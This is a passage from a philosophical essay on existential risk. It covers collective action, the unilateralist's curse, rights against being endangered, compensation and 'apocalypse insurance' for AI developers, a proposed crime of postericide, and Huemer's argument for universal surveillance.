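
The calculation also assumes that the actors fail independently. Laboratories that use the same equipment and training will tend to fail together, which lowers the probability that at least one fails. In the extreme case where either all of them fail or none does, that probability is only 1 per cent. The 87 per cent figure shows how small risks can add up, but it shouldn't be read as an estimate for any real industry.

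If 190 of the 200 actors agree to stop, the joint probability falls to about 10 per cent. But the ten who refuse may well be the least careful. If each of them has a 10 per cent chance of causing the disaster, the joint probability is still about 65 per cent.

### The unilateralist's curse

Errors of judgement can add up in the same way as accidents. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, imagine that any of the world's 20 most technologically advanced nations could cool the Earth by releasing sulphate particles into the air. Nineteen decide against it, but one estimates that the benefits exceed the costs and goes ahead, which affects the whole world.

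In their model, each actor wants only what is best for everyone. Each estimates the value of the plan, with a random error, and acts if the estimate is positive. If the true value is −1 and the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, each actor has about a 16 per cent chance of wrongly thinking that the plan is good. Although the estimates are right on average, the most optimistic one determines whether the plan goes ahead. By the formula above, the chance that somebody carries it out is about 50 per cent with four actors and about 97 per cent with 20.

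The name "unilateralist's curse" comes from the "winner's curse" at auctions. Armstrong (2016) explains in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* that the winner may have paid too much, since everyone else thought the item was worth less. Bostrom and his co-authors give a real example from Australia, where many people in the mid-nineteenth century could have introduced wild rabbits. In 1859 Thomas Austin, a wealthy grazier, imported a dozen or two, reportedly saying that a few "could do little harm". Their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

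The unilateralist's curse strengthens the case for coordination because it doesn't depend on selfishness, whereas premise 2 relies on people putting their own interests first. Governments that cared equally about everyone would still make mistakes, and the one that made the most optimistic mistake would act.

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which people who face the unilateralist's curse while acting for the common good should become less willing to act alone, by enough to cancel the curse. They could pool their evidence or take a vote. Letting the tallest person decide would also remove the bias towards action, though hardly anyone would accept it. Actors who cannot communicate can each require a higher estimate of an action's value before they act. In one version of the model, the estimate should be above 0.54 if there are two actors and above 1 if there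 are four. This requires each actor to know roughly how many others there are and to expect them to be equally cautious. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* argues that the curse does not affect every kind of agent.

Obeying national law is not always enough, since the nation most optimistic about a risky plan is the most likely to permit it. Sometimes a profession can organise itself instead. In 1974 a large group of American microbiologists agreed to pause research that combined DNA from different sources. The pause held until February 1975, when a conference at Asilomar produced guidelines for resuming the work.

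The curse also applies to vetoes. If a protective treaty needs the approval of all 200 states, and each has an independent 1 per cent chance of wrongly refusing, the treaty has about an 87 per cent chance of failing. Requiring unanimity therefore makes protection hard to put in place, even though it is a good way to stop people from doing something dangerous together.

An obvious objection is that much progress has come from people who defied the majority. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going for the United States, although most people with access to them presumably disapproved. As *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* points out, Bostrom and his co-authors admit that it is unclear whether their principle would have improved history on the whole. They reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and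 that pressure to conform used to be so strong that the curse may have usefully offset it.

The historical record contains only mistakes that people survived, because nobody would be left to record one that ended history. The case for collective action is most convincing where a single initiative could do irreversible harm and leave nobody able to correct it. It does not justify silencing people who merely warn of a danger or criticise a government.

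### One state or all of them

Preventing a catastrophe that would affect everyone doesn't necessarily require everyone's help. The economist Scott Barrett, in *Why cooperate?*, sorts global public goods by whose efforts determine whether the world gets them. For some, the single best effort is enough. Others depend on the combined efforts of all states, or on the state that contributes least, the "weakest link".

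Deflecting an asteroid needs only one successful effort. The Resources commentary describes a massive asteroid that will hit the Earth in 25 years and almost certainly cause human extinction. A single country would have good reason to pay for deflecting it, and cooperation would not be necessary. This is a counterexample to premise 2, because a country's small share of an enormous benefit can be worth far more than the cost. The incentive would be weaker if the asteroid had only a tiny chance of hitting the Earth, or if several countries could act and each waited for another. Other countries would also want a say if a failed attempt might shift the impact to their territory.

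Eradicating smallpox required every country's help. When the campaign began, the disease was killing over a million people a year, almost all of them in poor countries. Rich countries gained as well, because they could stop using a vaccine that was costly and sometimes dangerous. The last case of endemic smallpox was in Somalia in 1977, and the disease might have survived if health workers had not isolated the patient and vaccinated his contacts. The Somali government collapsed in 1991, and the commentary suggests that an eradication campaign would probably fail today. Containing a new pathogen could likewise depend on the country with the weakest health system. In such cases, each state has a reason to do its part as long as the others do theirs, so the main obstacle may be that some states lack the means. If so, paying for a poor country's clinics would do more good than threatening its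 government.

Limiting climate change depends on the total of all countries' emissions. When the commentary appeared, neither the United States nor China was responsible for more than a quarter of the problem, and industries could move from countries that limited emissions to countries that did not. A treaty therefore has to attract many countries, make them comply and require large cuts. The Kyoto Protocol did not give countries the incentives to do these things. The United States never joined, and Canada joined but was exceeding its limit by over 30 per cent.

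Barrett also has a chapter on "mutual restraint", or agreeing on what states should not do. The 200 laboratories are an example, since one careless laboratory can cause the disaster however careful the others are. Many dangers that people create, including engineered pathogens, seem to be at least partly of this kind, so the argument for collective action is stronger for them than for asteroids.

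Whether states cooperate depends on their knowledge as well as their interests. Barrett (2013) found that treaties can easily coordinate countries when the countries know exactly what level of damage triggers a climate catastrophe and the benefits of avoiding it are high relative to the costs. When the net benefits are lower, treaties typically fail.

The example of the 200 states shows how a known threshold helps. Suppose everyone knows that a fund of 40 will prevent the catastrophe and that anything less will achieve nothing. If 199 states have each paid their 0.2, the last state gains 20 by paying 0.2, so it will pay. Now suppose that there is no known threshold, and each unit of spending reduces the expected harm a little. A unit still produces 100 units of benefit for the world, but the state that pays gets only 0.5 of them. Its contribution of 0.2 brings it 0.1, so it is better off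 keeping the money, whatever the others do. States mainly need assurance that everyone will pay when the threshold is known, but somebody has to make them pay when it isn't. Since nobody has observed an existential catastrophe, people will rarely know exactly how much prevention is enough.

### Bostrom's international framework

Bostrom concluded from the public-good argument that, ideally, all people should share the cost and responsibility fairly through an international framework. If they cannot share the cost fairly, he wrote, they should still look for a system that provides roughly the right amount of protection. He was surely right that an unfair scheme can be better than none, though how to divide the burden and obtain consent are separate questions.

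Bostrom's other reason for international action was that many existential risks are beyond the control of one country, or even of most. If most countries ban a destructive form of nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of atoms, and enforce the ban at home, everyone is still at risk if a few less scrupulous countries go on developing it. An imperfect ban on ozone-destroying chemicals may be good enough, he argued, because each breach does limited damage, but a single breach of a ban on machines that copy themselves in the natural environment could end humanity.

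Bostrom doubted that states could always reach the necessary agreement. He thought strategic bargaining might make it impossible to pay all the irresponsible parties to sign a treaty, even if everyone would be better off with everyone in it. If the measure in the earlier example works only when all 200 states take part, signing produces a net gain of 3,960, and any state can demand a large part of that gain in exchange for its signature. If two states each hold out for 2,000, their demands total 4,000, which is more than the treaty is worth, and it fails. Bostrom was prepared to accept preemptive force in some cases of this kind.

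States can still do a good deal without a universal treaty. Bostrom suggested a public watchdog empowered to commission independent reviews of hazardous physics experiments before they take place. He also recommended "differential technological development", slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up those that protect against them, such as vaccines and sensors. A country that develops a good vaccine makes others safer even if its rivals have signed no treaty. His doubts about bargaining therefore count more against complete bans than against cooperation in general.

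### When coordination has to last

An agreement not to build a dangerous weapon has to last as long as people know how to build one, and that knowledge is not easily lost. By contrast, countries could stop vaccinating against smallpox once the disease was gone. If the agreement has a 1 per cent chance of collapsing each year, it has only about a 37 per cent chance of surviving for a century.

Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, gives a further reason for lasting coordination. Competition can push the world in a direction almost nobody would have chosen, which he calls an "evolutionary future". His example is the spread of farming. Early farmers were less well nourished and had more diseases than hunter-gatherers, but farming fed more people on the same land, so farming societies tended to win fights over territory. Over thousands of years, the hunter-gatherers died, moved away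 or took up farming themselves. Assadi thinks competition could also shape the distant future, for instance if settlers who cared only about claiming more space gradually displaced everyone else.

He considers three ways of preventing this: a world government, strong coordination among many states, or a strong advantage for defenders, which would let communities ignore competitors without being conquered. Suppose there is a 70 per cent chance that there will be no world government. If there is none, there is a 60 per cent chance that strong coordination will also be missing, and if both are missing, a 50 per cent chance that defenders will have no strong advantage. The chance that all three are missing is then 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 21 per cent. If competition inevitably decides the future without them, the chance of an evolutionary future is at least 21 per cent. These numbers are only illustrative,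 but to dismiss the danger, one needs to be very confident about at least one of the safeguards.

The argument shows what it would take for people to choose their future, but not that an unchosen future would be a catastrophe. Assadi leaves open how good or bad such a future would be and warns that trying to prevent it may increase other risks. The case is stronger for lasting coordination against weapons that could kill everyone.

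### If governments fail too

Individuals and firms may take too few precautions, but public choice theorists, who study politics on the assumption that voters and officials have interests of their own, would object that governments won't necessarily do better. A government can neglect a danger, spend money meant for prevention on its supporters, or use the danger as an excuse to gain power. Governments also create some of the risks. In Bostrom's account, the first serious human-made existential risk came from the nuclear arsenals of the United States and the Soviet Union.

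The Australian Treasury lecture contains much of the evidence for this objection. When prevention succeeds, nothing happens, so politicians get little credit for it and find it easier to win support by responding to a crisis. Individual voters have little reason to study existential risks, because one vote will hardly affect those risks. Many rich countries lacked enough protective equipment and testing capacity when the COVID pandemic began, despite repeated warnings from outbreaks of SARS, Ebola and other diseases.

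These failures are real, but several of them are also collective action problems. A voter who studies a risk helps everyone and gets almost nothing in return, just like a state that pays for a preventive measure alone. Leaving prevention to individuals would not improve their incentives. The sensible comparison is between imperfect governments acting separately and the same governments acting under an agreement that lets them check each other. The objection is a good reason to prefer simple agreements whose results outsiders can verify, and to distrust those that depend on unusually wise officials.

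There is reason not to depend on a single institution to detect these risks. If two monitoring agencies each miss 10 per cent of dangerous projects, and their misses are independent, only 1 per cent of those projects will escape both. The risk of catastrophe grows as more independent actors become able to cause one. Additional independent monitors reduce that risk, provided that any one of them can raise the alarm and get a response.

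### Coordination without central rule

Actors coordinate when they adjust their actions to a common rule or plan. Under central rule, one body can force the others to obey its commands. The difference is partly one of degree, since a treaty may set up inspectors or impose penalties, but states that join such a treaty can still govern themselves in everything else. Neither the worldwide smallpox campaign nor the Asilomar scientists' pause in their research required a world government.

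The scope and irreversibility of existential risks are reasons to coordinate against them. Justifying central rule would also require showing that looser arrangements cannot control the danger and that a central ruler would not be a greater danger. The second is especially hard to show, because an oppressive world government might itself become permanent. Members' freedom to leave a treaty makes it less reliable, but also less likely to trap them.

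Central control is easiest to defend when a single breach could kill everyone and some states refuse every reasonable offer. Even then, the body in charge needs power only over that danger. An agency might have the right to inspect every laboratory that handles a certain pathogen and to close the unsafe ones, without any say over taxes, schools or elections.

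## Whether endangering everyone violates anyone's rights

An agency that closes an unsafe laboratory restricts the people who work there before they have hurt anyone. If the laboratory was already infringing other people's rights by putting them in danger, closing it protects those rights rather than just sacrificing the workers' freedom for everyone else's safety.

This matters most to people who think the state may use force only to protect rights. Robert Nozick still held roughly that view late in life. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick’s Political Philosophy* quotes him as writing that a society should coercively demand only an "ethics of respect", which consists of negative rights. Someone who agrees may be unmoved by 10¹⁶ future lives but could still support prevention on the following grounds:

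1. Each person has a right not to be killed.
2. This right also protects her against a serious risk of death to which she has not consented.
3. Anyone who endangers everyone exposes each person to such a risk.
4. Anyone who endangers everyone therefore infringes the rights of each person, and violates them unless there is sufficient justification.

The argument doesn't depend on what the future is worth, so people who think extinction is bad only because of the deaths involved can accept it. With small changes it also covers catastrophes that kill nobody. Releasing a substance that sterilised everyone would infringe each person's right over her own body, and imposing a permanent dictatorship would infringe people's liberty. But if everyone freely decided to have no more children, nobody's rights would be infringed, and the argument would give no reason to stop them.

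### Whether a risk can infringe a right

Hardly anyone denies that people have a right not to be killed, but one could hold that it protects them only from actually being killed. A drunk driver would then infringe that right only if he killed someone. Likewise, a laboratory that risked everyone's life would infringe the right only if people died, so nobody could invoke it in time to prevent extinction.

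McKinnon (2017) points out in *Endangering Humanity* that many countries treat drunk driving as an offence even when it causes no accident. The prosecutor has to show only that the driver had drunk more than the limit, not that he was about to hit someone. Knutsson (2025), in *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters*, likewise finds it morally problematic to store explosives unsafely even if they never go off. He doesn't rely on rights himself, but he discusses the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson's proposal that everyone has a prima facie right not to be exposed to risk by others, which other considerations can override.

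Without exceptions, such a right would bring ordinary life to a halt. An aeroplane might crash into any house on its route, so every householder could forbid the flight. Nobody could drive, cook with gas in a block of flats, or go to work with a cold that might kill an elderly colleague. This is the paralysis objection. Hansson accepts that the right needs exceptions and calls the task of stating them the "exemption problem".

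### Thresholds

Perhaps a risk infringes a right only if it is large enough. Nozick (1974), in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, doubted that anyone who starts from natural rights could find a principled threshold. An arbitrary threshold might work, as it does for speed limits, but it is not obvious what it should apply to.

Suppose nobody may impose more than a one in a million chance of death on anyone else. A flight that imposes a one in a billion chance on the people below is permitted. But if a thousand factories each impose a one in two million chance on the same town, each factory stays within the limit while the townspeople face a total risk of about one in 2,000, which is 500 times the limit. The limit therefore has to apply to the total risk people face from an activity, and somebody has to divide the permitted risk among those who want to carry out that activity.

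For dangers on the largest scale, McKinnon adopts a test from the philosopher Henry Shue that doesn't require an exact probability. Under this test, once a possible loss passes a minimal level of likelihood, we should stop asking how likely it is if three conditions hold. First, the loss would be massive. Second, people understand how it would come about, and the conditions for it are building up. Third, preventing it would not take too many resources, given the size of the loss and the other demands on those resources.

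The test works best for dangers such as climate change, where scientists understand the mechanism, and less well for new technologies. McKinnon classes artificial intelligence, nanotechnology and synthetic biology as dangers about which people have much less evidence or reliable theory. Under Shue's test, a developer could argue that a danger doesn't count because nobody understands it yet, even though that lack of understanding is hardly a reason to feel safe.

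### Fair exchange of risks

Drivers endanger one another, but most people also gain from living in a society with cars, buses and ambulances. Hansson's own solution to the exemption problem is roughly that we may expose a person to a risk if it is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to her advantage. This explains why flying over a house is acceptable, since the people in it can fly too, or at least receive goods and visitors by air.

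McKinnon denies that global catastrophic dangers are comparable to reciprocal risks such as driving. A subsistence farmer endangered by a laboratory on another continent cannot expose its director to anything like the same danger. Only a few governments, companies and research groups can endanger everyone, so they and the rest of humanity do not exchange risks.

Something that endangers everyone might still violate no one's rights if it exchanges risks for benefits fairly. Suppose research on a virus adds one in a million to each person's chance of dying, but the resulting vaccine reduces that chance by 1,000 in a million. Everyone is then safer by 999 in a million, and it is hard to see what complaint anyone has. But if the vaccine reaches only rich countries, people elsewhere bear the risk and get nothing.

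Knutsson adds that the kind of benefit a risk brings matters. He compares driving fast to get an injured person to hospital with driving just as fast to give someone more pleasure. Pedestrians face the same extra risk in both cases, but only the first driver has a good excuse. He thinks exposing people to great harm is especially hard to justify for a "pure benefit", one that does not reduce anything bad. By that standard, a dangerous experiment that might cure a disease is easier to defend than one that would only satisfy curiosity.

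None of this yet distinguishes the end of humanity from other risks of death. Suppose one industry kills 8,000 people at random every year, while another has a one in a million chance each year of killing all 8 billion. In both cases, each person has a one in a million chance of dying that year, and the expected number of deaths is 8,000. If rights protect individuals, each person seems to have the same complaint against both industries. One difference is what the industries could do to make amends.

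### Nozick on compensation

Nozick asked whether people may cross the boundaries set by someone's rights if they compensate her. Full compensation, in his sense, leaves her no worse off than she would otherwise have been. If that were always enough, anyone could break a stranger's arm and then pay for the injury. Nozick objected that everyone would fear such attacks, including people who were never attacked and so never compensated. But requiring prior consent for every slight risk would forbid far too much, so he allowed some risky acts on condition that those responsible compensate the people they harm.

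Nozick also applied the idea of compensation to people whose risky activities are forbidden. In his example, described in the Fraser Institute's *The Essential Robert Nozick* (2023), a private protection agency dominates its area, but a few people insist on enforcing their rights themselves. Their methods put others at risk of violence, or at least make others fear it, so the agency may stop them but must compensate them. Warren (2026) argues in *The Background, Failure, and Aftermath of Nozick’s Attempt to Justify the State* that Nozick's justification of the state fails at every step. Still, one can reject Nozick's account of how a state could arise and accept that people owe something to those whose risky activities they forbid.

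Compensation after the event cannot work for extinction. After an ordinary fatal accident, nobody can compensate the dead person, but the person responsible can support her children, whom she may have cared about more than anything. The industry that kills 8,000 people a year could do this, but the industry that might kill everyone could not, because the children would be dead too. If permission to impose a risk depends on paying the victims afterwards, nobody has permission to risk extinction.

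### Apocalypse insurance

The alternative is to pay beforehand. Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher, made this argument in 2023 to show that even a strict libertarian could object to what companies developing advanced AI were doing.

Soares began with ordinary liability. Someone whose factory spreads lead dust over the neighbours should pay for the damage. But people can cause more damage than they can afford, and then the victims bear the loss. Liability insurance solves this by spreading the cost over many people. Soares thought letting people take such risks without enough money or insurance to cover the damage was a form of theft, because they keep the gains and leave the losses to others.

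Ordinary insurance is worthless against extinction because nobody would be left to collect. Soares therefore proposed that the developer pay everyone at risk in advance for permission to take the risk. He called this "apocalypse insurance", but it is a purchase, because the developer pays whether or not the disaster happens.

Paying in advance compensates people for the risk, not for their deaths. This makes sense when the risk is small, as when workers accept higher wages for dangerous jobs, but less so as the danger becomes greater or nearer, because money is worth little to someone who may not live to spend it.

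### What the payment might be

One commenter on the proposal estimated the bill. He used a 0.38 per cent chance that AI would destroy humanity before 2100, a figure from superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions). He valued the world at 20 years of its economic output and divided the cost into 77 annual instalments, from 2023 to 2100. If world output is about 100 trillion dollars a year, the calculation is

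0.0038 × 20 × $100 trillion = $7.6 trillion

$7.6 trillion ÷ 77 ≈ $100 billion a year.

These inputs were chosen in 2023 to illustrate the idea and are not a current estimate of the danger. If the risk were 10 per cent and the other figures stayed the same, the bill would be about 2.6 trillion dollars a year.

If 100 billion dollars were shared among 8 billion people, each would get about 12 dollars. In return, each would accept a chance of death of about one in 20,000 every year, if the risk is spread evenly over the period, which seems a poor bargain. The commenter acknowledged that his figure was far too low because it left out the value of human life. If people wanted 10 dollars for each one-in-a-million chance of death, they would want about 500 dollars a year each, or 4 trillion dollars a year in total.

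The commenter also noticed a loophole. Suppose a company expects its technology to give humanity control of resources across the universe, and plans to keep a tenth of them. It could offer to keep 9 per cent instead, a concession worth far more than 100 billion dollars a year if the plan succeeded. But the company would pay nothing now, and everyone would be in as much danger as before. Soares's argument requires a payment that people receive while they are still at risk, and under this offer they would receive nothing if the gamble failed.

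Insisting on cash also has a drawback, because it could stop a project with a 0.38 per cent chance of killing everyone and a 99 per cent chance of creating a near-perfect world if nobody could raise the money in advance. Many people might willingly take that gamble, which is a reason to ask them, but it doesn't entitle the company to decide for them.

### People who would refuse any price

Some people would not accept the gamble for any amount of money. If only one person in ten million refused, that would still be 800 people worldwide. An ordinary dangerous project can be moved away from people who object to it, but a project that endangers everyone endangers the objectors wherever it is. If it needs everyone's consent, a few people can therefore stop it.

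Nozick's rule requires full compensation for the people endangered, not their agreement, so it does not explicitly give them a veto. But full compensation must leave each person no worse off. If no sum could do that for someone, the rule forbids the project too.

How serious this is depends on the size of the risk. A person who says that no money could make her accept a one in a billion chance of death probably takes a larger risk when she crosses a busy road to reach a cheaper shop. Letting her refusal stop a useful project would bring back the problem of paralysis. At one chance in six, refusing any price is reasonable, and a right to life should protect her refusal. For the risks in between, somebody has to decide which refusals count, so payment does not remove the need for a threshold.

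### Who estimates the risk

Soares's proposal also gives great power to whoever estimates the risk. With the commenter's figures, even a one in 25 million chance of destroying the world costs about a million dollars a year, so an official who could choose the probability could bankrupt almost any business. One libertarian critic objected that the scheme penalises people for harm they are expected to cause rather than harm they have caused, and that lawmakers could use it against activities that ought to be free.

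Another critic warned that anyone who wants to restrict other people's freedom can invent a harm to justify doing so. One of his examples was a ban on homosexual activity, on the ground that God would otherwise strike the whole city. Defenders replied that disagreeing about whether a danger exists is different from refusing to pay for a danger that everyone agrees is real, and that courts would have to settle such disagreements.

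Courts settle similar questions about ordinary risks, but they usually have better evidence. Legislators can set the alcohol limit for drivers by looking at how often drivers at different blood alcohol levels kill someone. Nobody has such figures for extinction. This is a good reason to limit what officials may do on the basis of an estimate and to let others challenge it, but it doesn't justify treating the risk as zero, since that is also an estimate.

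### Rothbard's criterion

The economist Murray Rothbard would have rejected the whole approach. He held that people may use force only against a threat of aggression that is "palpable, immediate, and direct" and shown in an overt act. He feared that people could otherwise use vague future threats to excuse any kind of tyranny.

By this standard, a company whose technology might kill everyone in twenty years threatens nobody yet. Some of Rothbard's followers also apply the standard to ordinary risks. Walter Block concludes that flying over houses and running nuclear power stations violate nobody's rights. Another libertarian writer argues that anyone afraid of falling aeroplanes can move somewhere safer.

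Rothbard's worry about tyranny is well founded, since governments have often used distant or invented dangers to justify repression. But the advice to move assumes that there is somewhere safer to go. A householder under a flight path can sell the house and leave, though this may be expensive and unfair. Nobody can move away from a danger to the whole world, so libertarians can't answer complaints about existential risks this way, as they can with smaller risks.

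### The self-defence reply

Libertarians generally agree that people may defend themselves before an attacker has hurt them, for example by catching his arm as he swings. Suppose your neighbour stacks dynamite against your fence, lays a fuse and says he likes how it looks. He is on his own land and hasn't touched you, but you surely don't have to wait until he lights the fuse. Now suppose he is building a home-made nuclear reactor. He means no harm and is sure he knows what he is doing, but any reasonable person would expect a disaster. It seems you may stop him in this case too.

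These cases suggest that immediacy matters mainly because people who still have time have alternatives to force. They can talk to the neighbour, call the police or get out of the way. But if the last chance to prevent a harm comes long before the harm itself, waiting until the harm is immediate means losing that chance. Irreversibility therefore strengthens the self-defence reply, because people would have to stop a machine or pathogen before its release if nobody could recall it afterwards.

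The reply is weaker when disaster is unlikely. A reasonable person might be almost certain that the reactor will harm someone, whereas the superforecasters in 2023 put the chance of AI destroying humanity this century below 1 per cent. But the permitted force can vary with the risk. If a stranger points a gun at you with one live round among a hundred blanks, you may not be entitled to kill him, but you are certainly entitled to take the gun away. A small risk to everyone could similarly justify inspections or a temporary halt even if it could not justify violence.

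It also matters who acts. One defender of the self-defence reply imagined inspectors with a reputation for competence and for turning down bad projects. A reasonable person who came across a reactor would check whether the inspectors had approved it before trying to shut it down. He advised people worried about AI to persuade others first. An attack with almost no public support would probably delay a laboratory's work only a little, discredit the attacker's cause and lead other laboratories to hide what they were doing.

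Climate protesters often appeal to the danger of extinction to defend their actions. McLaughlin (2024), in *Existential Risk, Climate Change, and Nonideal Justice*, thinks this is where the idea of existential risk is most promising for theories of climate justice, because the worst possible outcomes may affect what people are entitled to do when resisting governments that fail to cut emissions. He has reservations about the term itself, partly because of what Indigenous peoples have already suffered.

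### People who will exist later

So far the argument has relied only on people now alive. Suppose someone buries a bomb under a school, with a timer set for 150 years. The children it will kill do not exist yet, but they will when it goes off, and they will have a right not to be killed. The bomber seems to infringe that right even though he acted before they were born, because that makes little difference to them.

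The non-identity problem, which Derek Parfit made famous, complicates the claim that endangering future people violates their rights. Who is born depends on exactly when each couple conceives a child. Any large change in how people live will alter those times, and after a few generations almost everyone alive will be someone who would not otherwise have existed. Suppose a world dictatorship takes over this year. A woman born under it in 200 years would not have been born without it. If her life is worth living, the takeover has not made her worse off, and it is unclear how it has wronged her.

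A right not to be enslaved or killed doesn't depend on how the person would otherwise have fared, so it can be violated even if the victim would otherwise never have existed. If the man who buried the bomb had also changed who was born, the dead children could not have had any other life, but he would still have violated their right by killing them. The same reasoning supports a complaint by the woman under the dictatorship, since the regime denies her freedom whatever caused her to exist.

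### People who would never exist

Extinction would prevent most future people from existing, so there would be nobody to hold the right. T. M. Scanlon's moral theory, contractualism, gives a precise version of this difficulty. Under contractualism, an act is wrong if it would be disallowed by any set of principles that no one could reasonably reject. Only individuals' own reasons count as grounds for rejecting a principle, so nobody can object merely because the world would contain less happiness.

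Finneron-Burns (2017), in *What's wrong with human extinction?*, applies contractualism to four possible reasons why extinction would be wrong. It would prevent many people from being born, end rational life and civilisation, cause existing people to suffer pain or death, and cause psychological traumas. She argues that contractualists can accept only the last two. A principle that allows people not to create someone places no burden on that person, who never exists and so has no interests, including an interest in existing.

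Beard and Kaczmarek (2019), in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, disagree. They consider the reply that not existing is as good for a person as a life that is neither good nor bad, so anyone we fail to create loses the difference between such a life and a happy one. This leads to another form of paralysis, because almost anything we do prevents somebody from existing, so somebody could object to almost every principle.

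Beard and Kaczmarek prefer an argument based on Parfit's last paper. Parfit held that existence can be good for someone without being better for her than never existing. People who fail to create someone who would have been happy do not burden her, but they do fail to benefit her. Beard and Kaczmarek see no reason why contractualists should consider only burdens. They point out that people have reason not to create someone whose life would be terrible, and argue that the interests of someone whose life would be good can count in favour of creating her.

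This argument seriously challenges the view that contractualists must ignore possible people, but it is much less convincing as an argument that such people have rights. If each of them had a right to exist, every couple who decided against another child would infringe the right of the child they might have had. Beard and Kaczmarek avoid this result by denying that claims to existence must be equivalent to the claims of existing people. But contractualists compare individuals' claims and do not add them up, so a weak claim does not become stronger because 10¹⁶ possible people share it. Their argument may provide a further reason against extinction, but a single existing person's stronger claim could outweigh it.

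Johann Frick explains the wrong of extinction without giving possible people any claims. He thinks humanity has "final" value, meaning it is valuable for its own sake. Fanciullo, summarising Frick's view, compares this to the value of natural wonders, great works of art and cultures. People who respond properly to such value will want humanity to survive. This value is a reason to protect humanity, but it doesn't give anyone a right.

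Rights alone cannot explain why many people think the last deaths in an extinction are so much worse than the earlier ones. In Parfit's comparison, a war that kills everyone infringes the right to life of 80 million more people than a war that kills 99 per cent. Calling it vastly worse requires an appeal to the value of the future or of humanity itself. But rights are enough to condemn recklessly endangering everyone, since the rights of 8 billion people are at stake.

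### A crime of endangering humanity

McKinnon proposes an international crime of "postericide", which a person commits by intentional or reckless conduct "fit to bring about the near extinction of humanity." The conduct must start or worsen what she calls an extinction mechanism, a process that, if it continued, would quickly reduce the world's population or kill everyone within a short time. As with drunk driving, a court could convict someone even if no disaster followed. A law that applied only after extinction could never lead to a trial, because no one would be left to hold one.

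McKinnon bases the crime on damage to human security, meaning people's reliable access to safety, food, health and other basic goods, now and in future. She hesitates to call this security an individual right. Suppose people became convinced that humanity should die out, and most of them stopped having children. Within a century the few who remained would be close to extinction and very insecure. If everyone had a right to security against everyone else, those who chose not to have children would have violated it, and would have had a duty to reproduce. McKinnon finds this unacceptable and suggests that security may be better understood as a public good that people need in order to enjoy their rights.

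Her example is a good objection to a broad right to security, but it does not affect the narrower right not to be exposed to a serious risk of being killed, because remaining childless endangers nobody's life. The narrower right may therefore be a firmer basis for the law, though it would leave out some dangers that concern McKinnon, such as the slow collapse of the institutions people depend on.

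The philosopher Larry May's theory of international crimes would exclude postericide. May holds that such a crime must normally attack people as members of a group smaller than humanity, such as a religion or an ethnic group, and someone who endangered everyone would not have singled out such a group. McKinnon regards this as a fault in the theory and prefers the account of Andrew Altman and Christopher Wellman, on which widespread violations of basic rights are enough for an international crime.

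McKinnon also argues that living people owe it to one another to preserve just institutions for those who come later, so someone who endangers those institutions wrongs people alive today. This argument takes account of the future without first settling whether future people have rights, though she thinks postericide wrongs future people too, as members of the same human community.

*International Criminal Law and the Future of Humanity* proposes a narrower crime of omnicide, the intentional destruction of humanity. It would not cover a laboratory director who knows her work is unacceptably dangerous but hopes for the best. McKinnon's law would cover her as reckless. Neither law would clearly cover a director who wrongly believes her work is safe. Yet the unilateralist's curse suggests that people who go ahead with a dangerous plan will often have made this mistake, so criminal law could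 not replace inspections and advance approval.

Campaigners have made a similar proposal for ecocide, the severe destruction of the environment. The definition in the Promise Institute's *The Crime of Ecocide* counts damage as long-term if it is irreversible or if nature cannot repair it within a reasonable time. A contributor to the ICC Forum's *Invited Experts on Ecocide Question* objects that, without wider reforms, the new crime would not reach the "legal persons" mainly responsible, such as companies. Postericide would face the same difficulty. McKinnon expects that states and large companies would usually commit it, but international courts try only individuals, so prosecutors would need principles for deciding which people are responsible for what a group did.

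McKinnon admits that her law might do harm in practice. It could weaken international courts that are already fragile. It would mostly threaten rich and powerful people, who might go to great lengths to hide what they were doing, and this could make the danger worse than it would be without the law.

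## Whether preventing catastrophe may override rights

People who endanger everyone can hardly complain if others stop them. But preventing a catastrophe may also involve watching, searching or even killing people who endanger nobody. They have rights against such treatment, so a defender of these measures has to show that a great enough danger overrides those rights. The case combines a forecast about technology with a claim about the limits of rights:

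1. As technology advances, individuals or small groups will eventually be able to destroy humanity.
2. Among billions of people, somebody who can do this will do it.
3. Only close monitoring of everyone can reliably stop them.
4. Governments may override rights when this is the only way to prevent a great enough harm.
5. The destruction of humanity is a great enough harm.
6. When individuals gain this power, governments may therefore monitor everyone closely.

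### Huemer's argument

Huemer (2020) made most of the forecast in a blog post, *The Case for Tyranny*. He had not previously thought any argument against libertarianism was very strong, but he presented this one as hard to answer. He wrote that freedom has been almost entirely good so far, partly because individual criminals could do only limited damage. The worst terrorist attack killed thousands of people, and only governments could kill more.

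Huemer expects this to change because technology keeps becoming more powerful and cheaper to use, and people can turn almost all of it to bad ends. Terrorists can fly a passenger airliner into a building. A cheap gene-editing device might let an amateur design a kitten, or a virus that spreads like Covid-19 and is as deadly as AIDS. If the trend continues for long enough, one person will be able to destroy everything.

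The second premise doesn't require a gloomy view of human nature, only that people differ. Suppose one person in a billion would use such a device in any given year. The chance that none of the world's 8 billion people would use it is

(1 − 10⁻⁹)^(8 × 10⁹) ≈ 0.0003,

or about 0.03 per cent. To keep the yearly chance of disaster below one in a thousand, no more than about one person in 8 trillion could be so inclined. Some of Huemer's readers suggested better moral education. He replied that evolution and culture already make murder and suicide rare, but not rare enough.

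Huemer considers two milder remedies. Governments could restrict only the most dangerous technologies, or people could build defences. He doubts both remedies, since nobody may be able to foresee every threat and destroying things is usually cheaper than protecting them. When the Soviet Union considered building a missile defence system, the American defence secretary Robert McNamara told its leaders that the United States would simply build more missiles, and they gave up the idea. The remaining option is to monitor everyone all the time, especially, Huemer says, government officials.

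He admits he chose the word "tyranny" partly to attract readers. He sees no interesting argument for concentration camps, or for banning private property or criticism of the government. He left a space in his list for a better alternative and asked readers to fill it.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom (2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody can put a ball back, because people cannot undo an invention.

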